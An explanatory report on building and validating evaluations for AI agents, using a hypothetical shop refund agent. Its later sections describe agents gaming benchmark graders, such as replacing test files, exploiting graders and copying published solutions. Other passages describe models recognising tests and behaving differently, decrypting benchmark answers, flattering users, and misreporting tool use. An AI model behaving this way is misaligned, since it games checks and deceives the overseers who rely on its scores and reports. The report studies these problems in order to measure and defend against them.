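It is therefore unclear whether people still overestimate the help they get from AI, or by how much, though there are some signs that they do. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. When asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, they gave median answers between 1.4 and 2 times. Both kinds of answer could be accurate. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, but the chart may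 add little to the project. An agent's developer who asks users only about time saved would get the higher number.

Seven people in the survey reported gains of ten times or more in at least two answers. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain in value. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial, but they may also have overcorrected or do work that AI helps with less. The survey also had the usual problem of self-selection, as only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

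### Advice that users later regret

Users change their opinion of some kinds of help once the consequences are clear. *Who's in Charge?* gives evidence of this from conversations with Claude. It covers chat rather than agents that carry out tasks, so it is only indirect evidence about a refund agent, but few other studies have ratings on this scale.

The researchers looked for conversations that could weaken a person's judgement. For example, Claude might confirm a false belief, decide for the user what is right or wrong, or take over a personal decision by writing every message the user sends to a partner. They had a language model classify about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, which involved false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300.

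The results on ratings come from a separate set of 563,612 interactions that users rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave 79.8% of them a thumbs-up. The share was higher for conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds. This pattern was consistent across subject areas, so generous ratings for topics such as relationships don't fully explain it.

The researchers then looked for signs that the conversation had affected what the user believed or did. Where users had adopted Claude's moral judgements or acted on its advice, the share of thumbs-up was well below average. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and came back to say things like "I should have listened to my own intuition." But where users had adopted false beliefs, ratings stayed above average. Some of these users had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of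 their new beliefs, and most still held them.

Waiting for consequences therefore helps only if the user can recognise that something went wrong. The refund agent could make a similar mistake by telling a customer that a refundable item can't be refunded. If she believes the agent, she may still be content with the service a month later.

The lower ratings after people acted don't establish that their opinions changed. The language model often identified these cases from expressions of regret, and people who say they regret a conversation are likely to give it a thumbs-down. They might have rated it badly before acting, too. Showing a change would require two ratings from each user, one before acting and one after. Anthropic also cautions in its summary of the study that very good and very bad conversations are probably over-represented among the rated ones.

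If users like advice that harms them, a developer who trains a model on their ratings could end up with more of that advice. The study tested a related risk from preference models, which predict which of several answers people would prefer. AI companies often use these models' scores to train chatbots. The researchers wrote 360 conversations that invited Claude to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to pick among them. The picked answers took over the user's judgement about as often as answers picked without the model. So the harm isn't automatic, at least with a preference model trained to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones. Relying more directly on users' approval can have worse results, as OpenAI found in 2025 when it had to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered people.

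### What ratings are good for

Ratings are still useful because how customers feel about the service is worth knowing in its own right. If the refund agent pays every refund correctly but makes people type their order number four times, the database will show a perfect result, but the customers will be annoyed. Bodhwani and colleagues accept satisfaction as a valid measure of the experience, but they object to substituting it for task success or vice versa. They recommend that companies check both before a release.

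Asking people also reveals problems that nobody thought to measure. In METR's second trial, the recorded times alone would have suggested that AI made little difference to the new developers. METR learned about the withheld tasks by asking the participants. It still plans to use questionnaires, and its later survey report describes them as a flawed but useful addition to benchmarks and experiments. They are cheap and can cover questions that are otherwise hard to study. METR suggests asking managers how much more their staff achieve with AI, since managers may give less biased answers than the staff themselves.

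Ratings can also contain some information about success when users can inspect the work. On the coding platform OpenHands, for example, ratings correlated weakly with whether users went on to push the agent's code to their project. Similarly, simulated users in *PersonaCUABench* gave lower ratings after checking failed work.

A rating is most informative about success when the user can see the result, has the skill to judge it, and answers after its consequences have appeared. A user who can see the result but lacks the skill may rate a wrong answer highly. Bodhwani and colleagues also looked at 31 maths-tutoring conversations that people had rated 8 out of 10 or higher, and found that 12 were incorrect. In one, the problem was how many passes 11 players make if each passes to every other player three times. The tutor correctly worked out that one player makes 30 passes, then gave the total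 as 165 instead of 330. The conversation was rated 10 out of 10. All the information needed to spot the error was on the screen, but someone who needs a tutor for this problem may not notice it.

The refund agent's customers can recognize only some of its failures. Suppose that in 12,000 of its 20,000 failed cases a month, the promised refund never arrives or is too small. In another 5,000, the agent wrongly refuses a refund and the customer believes it, and in the last 3,000, it pays a refund that the policy doesn't allow. If the shop asks customers two weeks after the chat whether they received everything the agent promised, and everyone answers correctly, it will learn about the 12,000. The other 8,000 customers will report no problem, so the shop will measure a success rate of 88% instead of 80%. To find those 8,000 cases, the shop needs someone who knows the refund policy and can look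 at the order.

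## Building a pre-deployment evaluation

A test designer can detect wrong refusals and overpayments that the refund agent's customers often miss, because the designer chooses the order and works out the correct refund before the agent starts. But someone has to build every task and its grader, and mistakes in either can shift a score by more than the difference between two agents' scores.

### Choosing the tasks

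Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures, such as those in a bug tracker or support queue. This can be enough early on, when each change to an agent tends to have a large effect. But the refund agent failed each of these tasks at least once, so its score on them is a poor estimate of its success rate over all cases. To estimate that rate, the shop also needs a random sample of recent cases. The shop can turn each case into a task by copying the order and request and removing personal details. It should report the two scores separately.

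A task should be specific enough that two people who know the policy would independently reach the same verdict on a run. Anthropic mentions that a task in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, could ask for a script without specifying where to save it, while the grader checks only one location. The refund agent's evaluation would have the same problem if the policy allowed either a refund or a replacement but the grader accepted only a refund.

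The designer also writes a reference solution, a known correct result that should pass every grader. If it fails, the task or the grader is broken. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends a program that solves the tasks automatically for this purpose.

Their findings also show the value of testing an agent that does nothing. *τ-bench* (2024), the predecessor of tau2-bench, includes requests that the agent should turn down, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent passed these tasks if it left the database unchanged, so one that returned only empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

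The shop still needs cases where the agent should not act. When Anthropic built tests for web search in its chatbot, it included questions that the model should answer from memory, because testing only questions that need a search could have produced a model that searches for almost everything. Suppose 15% of the shop's sampled cases call for a refusal. An agent that paid every claim without checking the policy could score up to 85%, compared with about 80% for the real agent, despite getting every refusal case wrong. Scoring refunds and refusals separately would reveal this failure.

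### One refund task

In one of the shop's tasks, a customer bought a coat for $120 and a scarf for $30 with a 10% discount code. She returned the scarf after 12 days. The policy allows returns within 30 days and refunds what the customer paid, so the correct refund is $27. A language model plays the customer, asks for $30, and objects once if the agent offers less. The task has four checks.

| Check | Grader | Condition for a pass |
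|---|---|---|
| Payment | Program | The test payment system shows exactly one new refund, for $27, to the original card |
| Side effects | Program | The coat's record and all other customers' records are the same as before |
| Identity | Program | The agent verified the customer before giving her any order details |
| Explanation | LLM judge | The agent told her the right amount and mentioned the discount |

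The first two checks grade the outcome. They follow Zhu and colleagues, who recommend comparing the parts of the database that should stay the same as well as those that should change, and accepting every end state that a correct solution could produce. For example, if the policy let the customer choose store credit, the payment check would have to accept that choice.

The identity check grades the steps the agent took. Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid approaches that the designer didn't think of. But an outcome check alone would pass an agent that told a stranger what the customer had bought and then refunded the right amount. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites work by Cao, Driouich and Thomas in which 27% to 78% of reported successes reached the correct end state while breaking procedure. A sensible compromise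 is to check only the steps that matter in themselves, such as verifying identity.

Programs grade quickly, cheaply and consistently, but they can be consistently wrong. Caban gives the example of a program that looks for the word "Paris" in an answer about the capital of France. It always accepts an answer denying that Paris is the capital. If the shop searched the agent's messages for "refund of $27", it would pass an agent that mentioned the refund only to refuse it.

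LLM judges can assess explanations that a program can't, but they can't reliably distinguish agents of similar quality. Anthropic recommends using a separate judge for each question, letting it answer "Unknown", and comparing its verdicts with those of human experts. In the shop, refund staff could grade a sample of the runs, along with any that a judge marked "Unknown".

The designer also has to decide whether to give partial credit. Partial credit distinguishes an agent that verifies the customer and finds the order but never sends the money from one that fails immediately. However, an agent that earned three quarters of the points on every task would average 75% without resolving a single case, so the average is not a success rate. The shop can use partial scores to see where runs go wrong, and count only runs that pass all four checks as successes.

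Each run should start from a fresh copy of the order database, payment system and mailbox. Otherwise, one run can help or harm the next. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by examining files left over from earlier attempts. The starting copy should also stay the same from month to month. In OSWorld, a test of agents that operate computers, 13 of 46 tasks using the Chrome browser broke because live websites had changed. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points.

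### Graders that reject good work

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on it and later 95%, without any change to the model. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* explains the rise. Replacing the benchmark developers' harness with Claude Code raised the score to 78%. The other 17 points came from changes to nine tasks. The developers checked the agent's answers to eight of them by hand and judged the answers correct, and they removed the ninth because it needed a dataset that was no longer online.

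Some of the rejected answers differed only slightly from the expected ones. Anthropic mentions a grader that rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…. In other tasks, the agent had used a valid method that the developers hadn't anticipated. The developers had less chance of noticing this when they built the benchmark, because the best agents then scored only about 20%. A grader that works well for weak agents may therefore need to be checked again when stronger agents arrive.

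This kind of review can only raise a score, because it covers only failed runs. The shop also needs to read some of the runs that passed. If 5% of passing runs were really failures, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

Reading transcripts can also uncover instructions that contradict the grader. Anthropic describes tasks from METR that asked agents to reach a stated score, while the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction therefore scored lower than models that ignored it. The flight booking that Opus 4.5 "failed" on tau2-bench by using a loophole is harder to classify as a grading error or a real failure, because an airline might not want agents to use the loophole.

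Audits of coding tests suggest that such errors are common even after careful review. Three experts reviewed each of the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified before its release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of these had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular solution, such as a function name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features nobody had requested.

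The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3, which are probably flawed more often than the rest. But even if all the other problems were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review with AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a separate review by software engineers found 249 (34.1%). Some tests were too strict, while others were so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. The best models had meanwhile scored 80.3%. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 of those 80 percentage points come from broken tasks.

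### Graders that accept bad work

Zhu and colleagues found that seven of ten popular agent benchmarks had flaws in how they graded outcomes. In SWE-Lancer, which tests freelance programming work, an agent could replace the test files and score 100% without completing any task. In KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, the grader tested programs on too few kinds of input and overestimated the share that were correct by about 31 percentage points.

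Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, had a coding agent search ten benchmarks for weaknesses like these. The agent found 219 flaws and, on nine of the ten benchmarks, built exploits that earned nearly perfect scores without solving a single task. These results show what an agent could do if it tried to cheat, so they can't be used to estimate how much of a published score is false.

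The researchers then had another agent repair the benchmarks and tried to break them again. On four benchmarks with a sound basic design, repeated repairs reduced the share of exploitable tasks to below 10%. Where the agent and the grader shared an environment, new exploits often got around the repairs. The shop can avoid much of this risk by running its graders on a separate machine that the agent cannot reach.

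*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,385 recorded runs from 15 benchmarks to see how often agents take such shortcuts in ordinary runs. It used a language model to look for evidence that a run had earned credit through an unintended route. The share of runs with such evidence ranged from zero in five groups to 67% in Frontier Science, a set of research problems. In most of the Frontier Science runs with such evidence, the agent had found the original paper and copied its solution.

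The selection of runs and the language model's errors both affect these percentages. Five of the groups contained only runs that had already looked suspicious, and all the Frontier Science runs had passed. In a sample that people had labelled, the language model recognised 29 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine ones.

The researchers had a comparison score without the shortcut for five cases. In these, the shortcut raised the score by between 0.45 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the worst case, an empty submission received full marks. Five cases are too few to estimate a typical correction for other benchmarks, but they show that a shortcut can inflate a score enough to make it meaningless.

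Whether a route counts as a shortcut depends on what the test is meant to measure. Looking up a paper is normal research, but it invalidates a test of whether the agent can derive the result itself. The refund agent should be able to read the shop's policy but not the file of correct refund amounts.

Transcripts are the main evidence for deciding such cases. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, language models read the transcript of every run, and the researchers checked each suspected exploit by hand. They counted an attempted exploit only if the agent's commands showed that purpose, because models differ in how much of their reasoning appears in the transcript. The shop could similarly have a model read all its transcripts and staff read those the model flags, plus a random sample of the rest.

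### Repeated runs

An agent may pass a task once and fail it the next time, so developers often run each task several times. They can summarise the results in two ways. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent has a 75% chance of passing a task on each independent run, then for three runs:

pass@3 = 1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

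pass^3 = 0.75³ ≈ 42%.

The first is useful when someone can recognise a good result and discard the others, as a programmer might with three proposed fixes. The second is more relevant to customer service, where people with the same request should get the same treatment. Neither replaces the ordinary success rate, such as the shop's 80%, which is the chance that one case goes well (k = 1).

*τ-bench* introduced pass^k and showed how to estimate it from a limited number of runs. Suppose the agent passes a refund task in four of five runs. There are ten ways to choose three of the five runs, and four of those choices contain only passes, so the estimate of pass^3 for that task is 40%. The developer repeats this for each task and averages the results.

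Applying the formula to the overall success rate can give the wrong answer. Suppose the refund agent always passes 60% of its tasks and passes each of the others half the time. Its success rate is 80%, so the formula gives 0.8³, or 51%. But the agent would pass all three runs on about 65% of tasks, which is the 60% it always passes plus one eighth of the other 40%. An agent with an 80% chance of passing each task would have the same success rate but would be less consistent.

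### How many tasks

The shop builds 200 tasks from randomly chosen cases and runs the agent once on each. If it passes 80%, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 5.5 percentage points.

The true success rate on tasks of this kind could easily be 75% or 85%. An estimate this rough may be good enough for deciding whether an agent is worth developing, but comparing two versions is harder because both scores are imprecise.

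Suppose a new version lowers the success rate from 80% to 77%. In live use, this would mean 3,000 more failed cases a month. The shop wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good. If each version runs on its own random set of tasks, the number needed per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900.

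The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 from the required chance of detection. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a fall half as large would take about four times as many tasks. With 200 tasks per version, the shop would reliably detect only falls of about 12 points or more.

Running both versions on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because the difficulty they share cancels out in a paired comparison. Only tasks that one version passes and the other fails affect the difference. Suppose the new version fails 8% of tasks that the old one passes, and passes 5% that the old one fails. The fall is still 3 points, but the variance term in the formula shrinks from 0.34 to 0.13, so about 1,100 tasks are enough. Pairing requires no extra runs, because the shop would have to run both versions anyway.

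Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates for a similar example that 969 tasks are needed to detect a 3-point difference. The correct number is about 730, because the variance under the example's assumptions should be 1/12 rather than 1/9. Either way, most companies with a few hundred tasks will miss differences of this size.

Running each task more often helps only up to a point, because it reduces the uncertainty from luck in individual runs but not the uncertainty from which tasks happened to be in the sample. Both kinds are present in the example where the agent always passes 60% of tasks and passes the rest half the time.

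| Evaluation | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 200 tasks, one run each | 5.5 points |
| 200 tasks, five runs each | 3.9 points |
| 200 tasks, unlimited runs | 3.4 points |
| 1,000 different tasks, one run each | 2.5 points |

If the shop treated its five runs of 200 tasks as 1,000 separate tasks, it would report a margin of error of 2.5 points instead of the correct 3.9. It can avoid this by averaging the five runs of each task and calculating the margin from the 200 averages.

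Near-copies of a task cause a similar error. If the designer rewrites one refund request in ten ways, an agent that misunderstands the policy may fail all ten. Miller recommends treating such tasks as a group when calculating the margin of error. This made the standard error about three times as large for DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. The software library *evalci* (2026) handles groups and pairs and estimates how many tasks a comparison needs.

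Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, to get steadier scores, unless the agent will also use that setting after release. Lowering the temperature changes the agent under test. It can also increase the differences between tasks, because the agent may always pass or always fail a task that it used to pass half the time.

### Regression, capability and reserve sets

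As the agent improves, the shop will want to check that it still handles old problems and find out what it still can't do. A regression set is for the first purpose and contains tasks the agent should pass almost every time, including past failures that developers have fixed. A capability set is for the second and contains tasks the agent often fails, so there is room to measure progress. Anthropic recommends moving tasks from the capability set to the regression set once the agent passes them reliably.

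A single failure in a regression set is a reason to investigate, but it shouldn't automatically block a release. If the agent has a 99% chance of passing each of 50 tasks, it will fail at least one about 40% of the time. The shop can rerun a failed task several times to see whether the agent has got worse at it.

Capability sets become less useful when agents solve nearly all of the tasks in them. METR (2026) had this problem with the tasks it uses to estimate how long a piece of work can take a human before a model's success rate falls to 50%. As models solved more of the tasks, the estimates became more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, but had a smaller effect on those for earlier models.

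Developers also tune an agent on the tasks they can see. Suppose the shop tries ten prompts on the same 200 tasks, and each prompt has a true success rate of 80%. On the mix of reliable and uncertain tasks described above, the highest of the ten scores will average about 83% through luck alone. If developers also rewrite the prompts to fix particular failures, the score may rise further without a matching improvement on new cases.

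The shop therefore needs a reserve set, which developers neither see nor use for tuning. It could build 400 tasks, use 200 during development, and keep the other 200 for the version it intends to release. If that version scores 83% on the first set and 79% on the second, the 79% is the better estimate. But the reserve loses its value if developers read its failures, make changes and test on it again. The shop then has to treat those tasks as development tasks and draw new ones from recent cases. CORE-Bench had a second set, built from different papers, that was to be used only once agents passed 80% on the first.

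Public tests can also leak into a model's training data. OpenAI checked SWE-bench Verified with models from three companies, and each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned about the setting from the software's release notes.

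Answers can also leak through the test environment. The Decoder reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' saved histories. OpenAI recommends writing new tasks privately and protecting published ones with passwords. It also recommends that developers filter training data for canary strings, which are unique pieces of text that mark a file as test material.

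The shop's private refund cases are unlikely to be in a model's training data, but if the agent can search old support conversations, it may find the case that a task came from, along with the amount that staff refunded. The shop should remove those conversations from the test copy before the first run.

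## Whether evaluation scores predict performance in use

An evaluation score can predict live results poorly even when the developer has written clear tasks, checked the graders and kept some tasks in reserve. Live work may contain a different mix of tasks, and real users may be harder to serve than simulated ones. The graders may also check less than users need, or the agent may behave differently because it recognises the test.

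### A different mix of tasks

The refund agent's 80% success rate combines 90% on small orders, which make up 60% of cases, with 65% on large ones. Suppose the shop draws its test cases in spring and releases the agent in December, when only 40% of orders are small. The live success rate will be 75%, even though the agent handles each kind of order as well as before. The shop can correct for this by weighting its test results to the mix it expects. But it can't do that for cases no test covers, such as refunds on gift cards it starts selling in November.

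Test designers often skew the mix of test cases on purpose by collecting ones that earlier versions got wrong. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI checked how well such collections predict misbehaviour after release. They used prompts from real ChatGPT conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. In 13 instances, the live rate of some kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Results on the difficult prompts had correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 7 of the 13, about as often as expected by chance.

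Difficult tests can still help developers improve an agent. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI turned the failures into evaluations and found that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in live use. It also recommends that evaluations match the mix and length of tasks in live use. Length matters because each extra step gives the agent another chance to make a mistake.

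### Simulated customers

In the shop's tests, a language model plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent, built on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, at up to 77.8%.

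The simulated customers were more polite than people and gave more information at once. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. A simulated customer might give a name, an email address, an order number and a date in the first message, while a person might only ask for help with a return. The agent has to find out the missing details from the person, which the simulation rarely tests.

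Real customers might also change their minds more often than GPT-4o does, but this study can't show whether they do. By a rough word-matching measure, GPT-4o switched approach in 19% of its messages and people in 8%. However, the participants were following written instructions, so they may have switched less often than customers with real orders would.

Some of the gap between people and simulators is ordinary variation between people. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and averaged the gap in success rates across the groups. Different sets of participants differed from each other by about 8 percentage points on this measure, while the 16 simulators with the most detailed results differed from people by about 10 to 22 points.

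*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's score also depends on which model simulates the customer. The same agent, on the same retail tasks from τ-bench, had a success rate of 67% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 76% with Sonnet 4.5. A company that switched simulators between two evaluations could mistake this difference for an improvement in its agent.

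They also recruited people for 18 of the tasks, chosen to cover six levels of difficulty. Overall, the agent succeeded 45% of the time with participants from the United States, compared with 50% in the simulated runs used to select the tasks. But the simulated runs underestimated success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. With people, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, and 39% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%. Part of this may be chance. An agent with a 20% chance of success will fail five runs in a row about a third of the time, so tasks selected because the agent failed all five runs would probably look easier in new runs, whether the customers were simulated or human.

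Success rates also differed between groups of customers, which the average did not show. The agent succeeded in 51% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39% of those with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52% and 33%, but the 33% is based on only 22 people. Differences between young participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria were smaller and could have been due to chance.

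Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed agent conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people, compared with 40% of those with simulated customers. Developers who read only simulated failures may therefore spend too little time helping the agent deal with confused or careless customers.

Making a simulator more realistic is difficult. When Zhou and colleagues tested a prompt based on their findings on 50 tasks, some of the simulator's habits became more human, but its average error in predicting success rates grew from 18 to 29 points. They suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check the ranking. The shop could ask people outside its support team to play the customer in 50 of its 200 tasks.

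### Code that passes tests but would not be merged

A grader can be correct about everything it checks and still not check something the user needs. METR measured this for code in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a reported problem from an open-source project and runs automatic tests on its fix. METR asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, to review 296 fixes by agents built on five models from mid-2024 to late 2025. The fixes covered 95 problems from three projects, and most had passed the tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each fix.

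Maintainers can disagree about good code, so METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. They approved 68% of these. METR divided each agent's approval rate by 68%, so an agent with 34% of its fixes approved would score 50%. On this scale, the agents scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests (standard error 2.7 points), compared with 35 points lower without the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests.

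Some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Someone who just wants a bug gone might be happy with the fixes that worked, but maintainers who have to look after the code for years have good reason to reject them.

The study doesn't show that the agents couldn't write acceptable code. They had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after review, and METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human fixes, which would make the 68% too high and the adjusted gap too large. But METR told the maintainers not to demand new tests with each fix, which made approval easier for the agents. Newer models might do better. There was weak evidence that the gap was growing, but it disappeared when METR counted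 only models that were the best available at their release.

METR also counted every fix that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject. When they reviewed a few of these, covering 27 problems, they found a valid fix for only one. The sample is small, and the tests probably reject more valid fixes than this on some problems. OpenAI explains that tests from open-source projects can be too strict because developers wrote them to check one specific change.

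A score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean that an agent can resolve 60% of a project's problems without further help. The gap between scores and performance in use also differs between agents, which makes scores less useful for choosing between them. GPT-5, for example, was substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models. Similarly, users of the coding platform OpenHands preferred a model that scored lower on most benchmarks.

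Graders and users disagree in a similar way about customer service, but there it is harder to tell who is right. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the people who played customers considered the task a success in 71% of the conversations that τ-bench's grader failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it passed. Some of these people were probably wrong, since a customer can't see the database, and Bodhwani and colleagues found that satisfaction with a conversation was a poor guide to whether the work was done. But the benchmark also has known errors.

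The refund agent could pass all four of the shop's checks and still leave work for staff. For example, it might refund the right amount, $27, but record the scarf as damaged. The warehouse might then throw away a good scarf, or staff might have to correct the record. If staff have to correct it, the case counts as a failure by the shop's own definition, but none of the checks would detect the error.

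### Models that recognise tests

Current models can often tell a test from live use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of both and asked which was which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each of three American companies did better than its predecessors. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that Chinese models nearly caught up with American ones in a few months.

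These experiments show what models can do when asked, which differs from what they do during ordinary work. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only 5 of 25 models had a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests.

Some newer models react much more strongly to signs that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt agents into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls these results tentative, and they come from a single environment.

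Anthropic looked for signs of evaluation awareness inside its Mythos 5.2 model. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, a language-model judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company said little about how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the audit made the model look better or worse than it is.

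Models can behave worse in tests than in use, although developers often worry that models behave better when they know they are being watched. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar live situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose moved its success rate substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose moved the rate substantially in the other. The gaps were largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly, so they may arise partly because models misunderstand what is being tested and try to pass a different test.

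Recognising a test can also inflate a model's ability score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answers. Because the effects go in different directions, developers can't apply a standard correction to their scores. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

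The shop can look for obvious clues that distinguish tests from live use by giving a model a mixture of test and live transcripts and asking it which are tests and why. If every test customer has an order number beginning with 000, for example, the shop can replace the numbers with realistic ones, run the same tasks again and see whether the score changes.

### Evaluations built from live conversations

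Building evaluations from real conversations removes many of these clues and gives a realistic mix of requests. According to the Longterm Wiki, OpenAI's first production evaluations, from December 2025, had much lower recognition rates than its other pre-release tests. Williams and colleagues used a later version to forecast how often new models would misbehave in ChatGPT.

The researchers took conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying information. They cut each conversation at a randomly chosen user message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, they graded live conversations the same way and compared the rates of misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

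This method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for difficult prompts. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the live ones as tests. It classified at least 98.9% of the runs in each of six groups of conventional tests as tests.

Predicting the size of the rates was harder, and the forecasts were typically within a factor of two to five of the live rate. For GPT-5.4, assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's was about as accurate as the new method. The new method came closer in 11 of 20 categories but wasn't more accurate on average. It came closer in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed a lot. Its worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser tool to do sums while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2,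 about 21 times as high.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test software and the live product, which engineers can reduce. A harder problem is that agents' actions have effects outside the conversation. An old conversation contains only the replies that tools gave at the time, so if a new agent makes a different call, nobody knows what the tool would have returned. Connecting an unreleased agent to the live tools would show what they return, but the agent could then send real refunds or delete real files.

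Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate tool replies in about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees. They gave the model the original run, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool replies and read-only access to some services. They then showed another model a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real. It chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the simulating model didn't have the extra material. The simulated replies looked realistic, but a realistic reply can still be wrong. For example, a simulated payment system might accept a refund that the real one would block.

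The choice of conversations creates other limits. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of 1 million, and old conversations can't contain requests for features that didn't exist yet. Williams and colleagues also had to leave out business customers and conversations with attachments. If the shop did the same, its sample would omit customers who send photos of damaged goods, whose cases may well be harder than average.

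The method also regenerates only one reply, and the old conversation doesn't show how a real customer would respond to it. The shop could restore a copy of each order and payment record to its state at the customer's first message, run the new agent on that copy, and have a language model continue as the customer. This would keep the real mix of requests but bring back the problems of simulated customers. Williams and colleagues measured misbehaviour, so it is still unknown how well such a test would predict the share of refunds an agent gets right.

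### Comparing past forecasts with live results

A team that has shipped a few releases can check whether its evaluation scores predict live performance. For each release, it records the changes in evaluation score and live success rate from the previous version, then counts how often both moved in the same direction. The live rate should come from checked outcomes and, if possible, an A/B test, because otherwise a change in the customers could look like a change in the agent.

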